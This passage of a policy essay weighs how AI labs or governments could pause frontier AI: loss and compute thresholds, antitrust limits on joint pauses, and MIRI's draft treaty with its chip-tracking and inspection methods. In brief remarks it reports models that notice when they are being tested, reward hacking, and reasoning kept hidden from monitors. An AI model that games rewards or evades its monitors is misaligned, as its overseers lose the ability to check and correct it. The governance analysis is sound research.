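A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, and loss doesn't measure those gains. Pachocki himself admits this weakness.

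Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could change the end of pretraining so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as good, and its customers wouldn't know or care. Faking a low score on a capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what was intended. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour scored 3.19 for its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, and 2.67 for its largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that larger models behave better, as Kaplan partly concedes, because Fable was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. Better pretrained models can also do more of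 their reasoning without writing it down, which worries OpenAI. Kaplan answers that the models that monitor them will improve as well.

Compute would be easier to cap, but it has become a poor guide to capability. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

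Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. Together these measures would be harder to game than a single number, but they would give companies more to argue about. His preference doesn't look especially self-interested, since a cap based on Anthropic's capability index might well stop Anthropic first. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on that index and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, though Astra was tested under less favourable conditions.

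Whichever measure they choose, the companies will need a common test. Loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so Anthropic's figure of 0.225 for its November model can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.732. Microsoft showed that a direct comparison is possible when it tested a model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's tokens. Mowshowitz quotes the result, 0.819, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

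### Why competition law may forbid a pause

The Irish Times reported that AI companies were afraid of breaking antitrust law if they agreed to pause. They have reason to be, because the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally condemn rivals who agree to produce less, whatever their motives. An agreement not to develop better products comes close to that. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to do so. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

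AI companies would argue that their agreement protected the public, whereas the carmakers' agreements harmed it. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, because it thought cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court ruled that only Congress could decide that competition itself was bad for safety. Rivals have more freedom to agree on common safety tests, and courts would weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. An agreement to test models thoroughly therefore carries much less legal risk than an agreement not to train them.

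Each company could instead set its own limit. The law allows rivals to behave alike if they haven't agreed to, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's common limits as something labs would adopt individually. But a promise to pause only if rivals do looks more like an agreement than an unconditional promise does. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. A company's lawyers would probably worry about a public offer to pause if others do, even though it isn't an offer to raise prices.

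The companies can lobby together for a law because the courts protect joint petitions to the government. They could also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a particular plan. A favourable answer would reassure them but wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. If the president finds a threat to national defence, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, which give them a defence against antitrust claims. The Trump administration used the Act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow AI would require a president who wanted a slowdown. Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

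The White House accord doesn't protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known and approved of it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the AI companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. The exemption for workers who act together wouldn't help their employers. Congress could exempt a pause or, more simply, impose the same limit on every company, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

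### Restraint after a stock market listing

Investors who have paid for fast growth may resist a long pause. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale and began trading on 19 November, and OpenAI plans to list as well. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. It also wrote that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers would want such a disclaimer in any prospectus, but it is awkward for a company that was asking everyone to slow down.

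There is little sign so far that the listing has made Anthropic less careful. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning news of the six-week delay came out, although index funds had to buy them that day regardless. Mowshowitz had expected the rules for newly listed companies to keep Anthropic from publishing its loss figures until at least 14 December, but Kaplan published them on the 4th. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its public purpose against shareholders' profits. A year-long delay would be a much harder test than the six-week one.

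The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise that Anthropic had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

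Twelve days later, Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic leads by example, and that other companies copy its safety practices because they compete for the same recruits. He conceded that being ahead also speeds up the field. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are so large, and because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Such a pause would remove only the worry about authoritarian states, so his other two reasons suggest that he would not.

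## How an international agreement would work and be checked

A treaty could bind every AI developer in the countries that signed it, including Chinese developers that a pact between American companies would leave out. Because the governments would not trust each other, much of the treaty would have to cover how to check compliance.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen articles, each with a commentary. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. They acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to sign, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this when they published the draft in conference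 proceedings in July.

### Two governments and three thresholds

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could later admit other members. A technical body under the Council would keep the register of chips, review training runs and update definitions. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council agreed.

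Scher and colleagues centre the agreement on the United States and China because of how soon rivals could catch up. They estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused but didn't restrain anyone else, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft bans superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a model meets that definition, so in practice the draft limits the compute used for training.

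Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty, because many of those are above the main limit and anyone can download some of them. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

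These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and California's frontier AI law starts at 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues set them low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve.

### The thresholds in chips and days

The length of a training run in seconds is its total FLOP divided by the number of useful operations all its chips perform per second. The draft measures chips against the Nvidia H100, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If training uses 40% of that, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take one chip about 79 years and 1,000 chips about 29 days.

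Scher and colleagues assume a faster rate. In their estimate, the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak speed, and run at half that peak. Each H100 then does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the same run takes one chip 32 years and 1,000 chips 11.7 days. Inspectors would be wise to plan for the faster rate, since anyone cheating would use it.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at the slower rate | Time at the faster rate |
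|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours |

The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips without supervision. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own them. Sixteen H100s could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in a week but would need at least two years to reach the banned level.

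The draft requires continuous monitoring of large data centres because one could break the limit in an afternoon. A data centre with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, in 12 to 29 days. A government that expelled the inspectors might therefore train a frontier model before the others had agreed on a response. If countries destroyed their chips and closed the chip factories, Scher and colleagues think a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against requiring this so that people could keep using existing AI.

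### Registering the chips

Every cluster above 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Companies would still own their chips, and the largest data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters would move them into shared buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would have 120 days to register everything. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

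Under the plan, governments would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, which seems to conflict with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker every year as algorithms improve. If training efficiency keeps tripling annually, as Scher and colleagues assume, it will be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times higher after three years. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. After a little over four years, the same legal run would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

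To keep capabilities from rising, the technical body would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² within three years and lower the limit on unsupervised clusters from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so anyone with two to six PCs could reach the new limit and would become a concern for inspectors.

Progress could also be faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If AI agents doubled the speed of research, the 27-fold gain would take 18 months.

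The draft would therefore also restrict research on methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on ways to train a model across many small sites. The technical body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. It would also test models that developers had trained legally, and lower the thresholds if these models kept improving despite the restrictions.

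A ban could slow frontier research a lot even if some people broke it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on this research to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If 10% of the effort produced 10% of the usual progress, efficiency would rise 1.4-fold in three years instead of 27-fold. The remaining researchers might make more progress than that because they would duplicate less work. If progress depended on the square root of effort, efficiency would rise 2.8-fold.

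Enforcing the ban would be difficult because early experiments need little hardware. About half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Someone doing this research in secret would still struggle to tell which ideas were good, since many that work on a small model fail on a large one. But AI agents could eventually run such experiments with hardly any people involved.

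### What open research would lose

Members of the treaty could not fund, publish, teach or host banned research. A university researcher who discovered a much cheaper way to train language models would have to report it through a secure channel and keep it secret. The draft exempts work on specific applications such as drug discovery, but a better way to train a model on medical images may also work for a chatbot. Officials answering to two governments would decide whether such work was exempt.

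Technical safety work might suffer too. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but a technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably can also make them more useful, so it might need permission.

The United States has a precedent for secrecy on this scale. Since 1946, its law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. A case in 1979 might have tested whether this violates freedom of speech, but the government dropped it. AI research is much larger and more public than nuclear physics was in 1946. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend its top conferences, and millions more know the basics.

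They say they are "not excited" about restricting research, and they suggest paying displaced researchers to do something else. An international centre did this for Soviet weapons scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. Paying AI researchers would be expensive because they now earn millions of dollars a year, but losing track of them would be much worse.

### Following chips from the factory

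Inspectors would have to monitor the chips they know about and search for hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that as the permitted amount of compute shrinks, the search would fail before the monitoring does.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make the special memory these processors need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a registered building, which would stop a country from secretly stockpiling new chips. Taiwan could accept inspectors without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

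Chips become harder to trace once distributors sell them to small resellers around the world. Buyers can forge documents or buy through shell companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain untraced even after further work.

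Governments can already monitor factories and restrict exports. A worldwide register of serial numbers would take more engineering but no new science, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### Checking where chips are

A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded question, and the chip signs the answer with a key that only it holds. If the answer arrives within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. A slow answer doesn't reveal much, since the owner may have delayed it on purpose.

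*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have built a simple location check for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own. In March, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously backed a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The method should detect when someone moves a chip after installation. It can't locate a chip that is switched off or still in its crate, and a skilled cheat might take over the trusted server.

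Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to the nearest American embassy within a day or two. No government does this yet, but a small number of requests could reveal that chips are missing. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors ask for *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 5% missing, 60 requests would give a 95% chance. With 1% missing, the same chance would take about 300.

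### Checking what chips do

Watching how chips are used is the least mature kind of verification. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the jobs that its operator declared. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Software that looks for signs of AI training has recognised it with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has shown that the software works when the operator disguises the job.

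*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking a cluster's traffic at the cable that connects it to the outside world. The United States and China would then not need to agree on a processor they both trust, which could be hard when each suspects the other of building in a back door.

Ideally, chips would count their own operations and resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to put into use in sufficient numbers. Even if work started now, they would not be widespread until 2032 at the earliest, several years after AI companies expect to have automated much of their research.

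Two technical trends make compliance harder to check. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers, so this training looks more like ordinary use. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over normal internet connections, so someone breaking the agreement might not need one big cluster, though these models are still far smaller than frontier models.

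If inspectors couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, the draft would require its owner to switch off the chips. This is crude, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to work because inspectors can cut the power to a whole building and check that it stays off.

### Site visits

Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use. Inspectors would compare the chips in a building with the register, and they would quickly notice if thousands were missing. But dummy servers can apparently fool them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with dummies that carried copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines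 actually run. Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can fake the video, so an inspector would have to give the staff unexpected instructions during the call.

Under the draft, inspectors could also visit undeclared sites up to 20 times a year in each country, which would have 24 hours to let them in. But the Executive Council must approve each visit by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. This seems to be the draft's worst flaw, because these are the two countries most able to cheat. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a similar inspection, though nobody has ever requested one. A veto under the AI draft would at least make the other country suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other.

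### Whistleblowers and spies

Whistleblowers could expose secret projects that inspectors don't know how to find. Scher puts them first among his methods for catching such projects. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

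The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about a secret project. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 300 staff would have a 95% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 staff would have an 18% chance. A government could lower those odds by choosing loyal people, telling each of them as little as possible, and automating research so that it needs fewer staff.

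The small number of technical staff at the leading AI companies makes interviews more practical. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000, so intelligence agencies could keep track of most of them and notice if a group of prominent researchers suddenly disappeared from public life.

Spy satellites are a mature technology and work well on large sites. A building with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

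That test involved data centres whose owners weren't hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could perhaps conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Even 10,000 would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in four to ten months. Satellites alone therefore can't enforce the limit. The treaty would depend on chip records and on people reporting what they know, and both would work better if governments started keeping good records before they signed.

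### Joining, staying out and leaving

Scher and colleagues expect countries to agree to all this in stages. In their hypothetical path, the United States and China begin by promising not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They also start tracking chips within their own borders. Next they open secure lines between officials and warn each other before large training runs. Then they negotiate limits and test the inspections together before the full treaty takes effect. The last two stages are for making superintelligence safe and eventually building it.

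The path has no dates, and its slowness conflicts with the rest of the argument, because Scher and colleagues warn that with every year of delay, more chips spread around the world and a dangerous model becomes cheaper to train.

Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could rent computing power from members under supervision, although members might stop renting it to them too. Most countries would therefore have a strong reason to join, but they would have little say as members because the Council could amend the treaty without their consent. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving a few chip-producing states so much power over them.

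A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A small country might have to accept this, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China do so. Scher and colleagues mention that the two countries could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, though they left this out of the draft agreement.

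### Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

Article XII lets any member act if it has credible evidence that a country or group, even one outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of it. Except in an emergency, the first steps are sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, the member may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. It has to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat is gone. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

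An agreement that allows air strikes sits oddly among peaceful methods. Campaigners who condemn a firebomb at Sam Altman's house would be asking governments to threaten something much more destructive. They could answer that a state acting under published rules differs from a lone attacker, and that few laws work without enforcement. MIRI adds that a government afraid of superintelligence might attack even without a treaty, and that a treaty gives it other things to try first. Scher and colleagues note that similar treaties usually leave the use of force implicit, but they state it explicitly to deter cheating and make the power harder to abuse.

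These are reasonable answers, but force would be hardest to use against China and the United States, where it matters most because they are closest to superintelligence. A military strike on a small country might succeed, but one on either of them could start a nuclear war.

Governments can also be wrong about what is inside a building. International inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, partly because they concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. Mistakes would be easy to make with AI, because a data centre used to train a banned model looks the same from the air as one used to answer customers' questions.

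The legal basis is doubtful too. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model isn't an armed attack, so they have to stretch the right to cover prevention. Members could promise not to retaliate against each other, but that promise wouldn't bind countries that never signed the agreement.

Governments could adopt the draft without its military part and still have sanctions and control over the chip supply. That version would fit a nonviolent movement better, but a determined government might put up with the penalties, as North Korea did after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb.

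### A milder treaty

Other proposals would restrict much less. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would require a licence for large training runs and ban only the very largest. The table uses the limits Koopmanschap and Barten list for his proposal, with the limit on computing speed converted into H100s.

| | MIRI's draft | Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
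| Permission needed above | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Clusters supervised above | 16 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |
| Time for 10,000 hidden H100s to reach the ban | 1–3 days | 3–8 years |

A high cap is much easier to check, as the last row shows. Passing 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take roughly 32,000 to 79,000 H100s, and a site that large is hard to hide. University laboratories and small companies could mostly carry on as before. An international agency could carry out inspections, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent.

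But the ban might not slow anyone down for years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of the compute it allows, and if efficiency kept tripling every year, a run at the limit in three years would be equivalent to one using 27 times as much compute today. A developer could also keep improving a licensed model through further training, which typically uses less than 1% of the original run's compute. Any delay would therefore have to come from the licences. If officials refused them until a developer could show adequate safeguards, the treaty would work like the capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November, with a regulator to enforce them. If officials approved every application, they would mostly just gain information from the treaty.

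Governments that had registered clusters above 1,000 H100s for a few years would already know where most of the chips were, so they could lower the cap much faster than governments without a registry.

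## Whether states would sign, and whether such treaties work

Governments sign many treaties, but most of those researchers have measured seem to have changed little. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) found 224 studies that quantified the effects of a treaty between more than two countries. Only about 82 reported enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Because the studies measured very different outcomes, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty).

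Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments joined for diplomatic credit and expected no penalty for ignoring the treaty.

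Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This counts against an AI agreement that only asks governments to report incidents and let auditors in. It is more encouraging for a draft like MIRI's, which would cut off a cheater's supply of chips. Treaties among fewer countries also did better, and those with fewer than about five did best, which would suit a deal that starts with the United States and China.

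However, a Z-statistic depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data behind it. Trade researchers can compare thousands of pairs of countries every year, while only a few dozen countries have ever considered building a nuclear bomb. A security treaty could therefore work well and still look like a failure. The analysis also left out treaties between two countries, such as the 1987 missile agreement between Washington and Moscow.

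Political scientists' deeper worry about nearly all research of this kind is that governments may mostly join treaties they would have obeyed anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract such governments and still constrain its members. The same problem affects the finding on enforcement, because a government that plans to cheat won't sign a treaty that would punish it. Treaties with penalties may therefore look effective because only willing countries joined.

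Researchers have tried hardest to solve this problem for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Six of 13 studies found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. One of the most careful studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that had seemed equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member 1.14%. The matching can't be perfect because countries that want a bomb hide the signs, but the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

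### Nuclear weapons, CFCs and germs

Three treaties resemble a ban on superintelligence more closely than the average treaty does. The NPT limits the spread of nuclear weapons, the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons.

| | NPT | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
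| Visibility of violations | Moderate: tests are obvious, but countries have hidden whole programmes | High: air samples reveal large emissions | Low: a weapons laboratory looks like a vaccine laboratory | High for big data centres, low for small experiments |
| Actors that matter | Dozens of states able to build a bomb | A small number of chemical companies | Any state with modern biology | Two states, a handful of developers and a few chip suppliers |
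| Substitutes | Nuclear power, protection by an ally | Other chemicals | Nuclear weapons, for the great powers | Existing and specialised AI |
| First warning to entry into force | 1945–1970 | 1974–1989 | 1925–1975 | No treaty yet |

The Montreal Protocol is the standout success. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Countries signed the protocol in 1987, and production of ozone-depleting substances has since fallen by 98%, according to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*. Manufacturers could sell replacements, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists also detected cheating. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned gas, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down.

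The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union helped to negotiate it while expanding a secret weapons programme. The moratorium on recombinant DNA had also failed to stop that programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and defence research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the convention's verification problem with the one facing AI.

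The NPT's record is somewhere in between. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has built a bomb while under the treaty and its inspections. North Korea withdrew three years before its first test. Iraq stayed in and may have been less than a year from a test when war exposed its programme in 1991. Inspectors then began looking for undeclared sites too, and 133 countries have since accepted stricter inspections. A treaty can evidently improve after a failure, though the failure in Iraq was nearly a disaster.

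Frontier AI has a concentrated supply chain, as CFCs did, and great military value, as nuclear weapons do. Research on better algorithms is more like biological research because a small team can do it out of sight. The least favorable condition for an AI treaty is the lack of a good substitute. A refrigerator works well enough with a different gas, but a government that wants the most capable AI won't be satisfied with a less capable one.

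Time is also short. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If that counts as the first warning, a treaty as slow as the Montreal Protocol would take effect in 2038, and one as slow as the NPT in 2048. A frightening event can make states agree much faster. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a ban on most nuclear tests in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, though they had been negotiating since 1958.

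None of these treaties offers a model for ending a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed them and several others, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement. A ban on germ weapons can do without such criteria because nobody expects to need the weapons again, but countries that stopped AI research only until it was safe to continue would need them.

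### What Trump and Xi agreed

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed a pause, but Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to talk about AI's risks when they met in Washington in September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the dialogue is about AI in general, not specifically systems far more capable than people.

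Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. But each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, which the United States has not yet done. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allowed.

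The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

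Xi conceded little, since China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* had already called for human control of AI in October 2023. Joe Biden and Xi set a firmer precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments included this in their published accounts. As Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. Even if both countries kept to it, they could go on training models as fast as before.

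Trump's stated position leaves little room for a treaty. He said in Shenzhen that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it". In September he had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A different president might disagree, but a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

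### Britain, the G20 and the United Nations

Britain wants a broader agreement, and on 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will adopt a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public good and be kept from those who would misuse it.

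None of the guardrails limits compute, capability or the speed of development. But a government that took human control seriously might have to forbid recursive self-improvement until someone could show that people would remain in control. Burnham described self-improving AI as a dangerous tipping point, and Britain's AI Security Institute told him that it had come much closer in recent months. The institute was "highly uncertain" whether capabilities would outpace human oversight, but it thought they could.

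Burnham admitted the world couldn't wait for the Manchester summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), he recalled in a September speech the small working groups the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis. They agreed on principles, which each country then put into practice itself. Doing the same for AI could be faster than drafting a treaty, but banks already had national regulators who could enforce new rules, and AI companies mostly don't.

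The G20 has issued statements about AI for years without restricting it. Its 2019 AI principles are non-binding. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none discussed AI in terms of competition, a race or rivalry. He takes this as evidence of real cooperation, but it may only mean that diplomats avoided the subject most likely to divide them.

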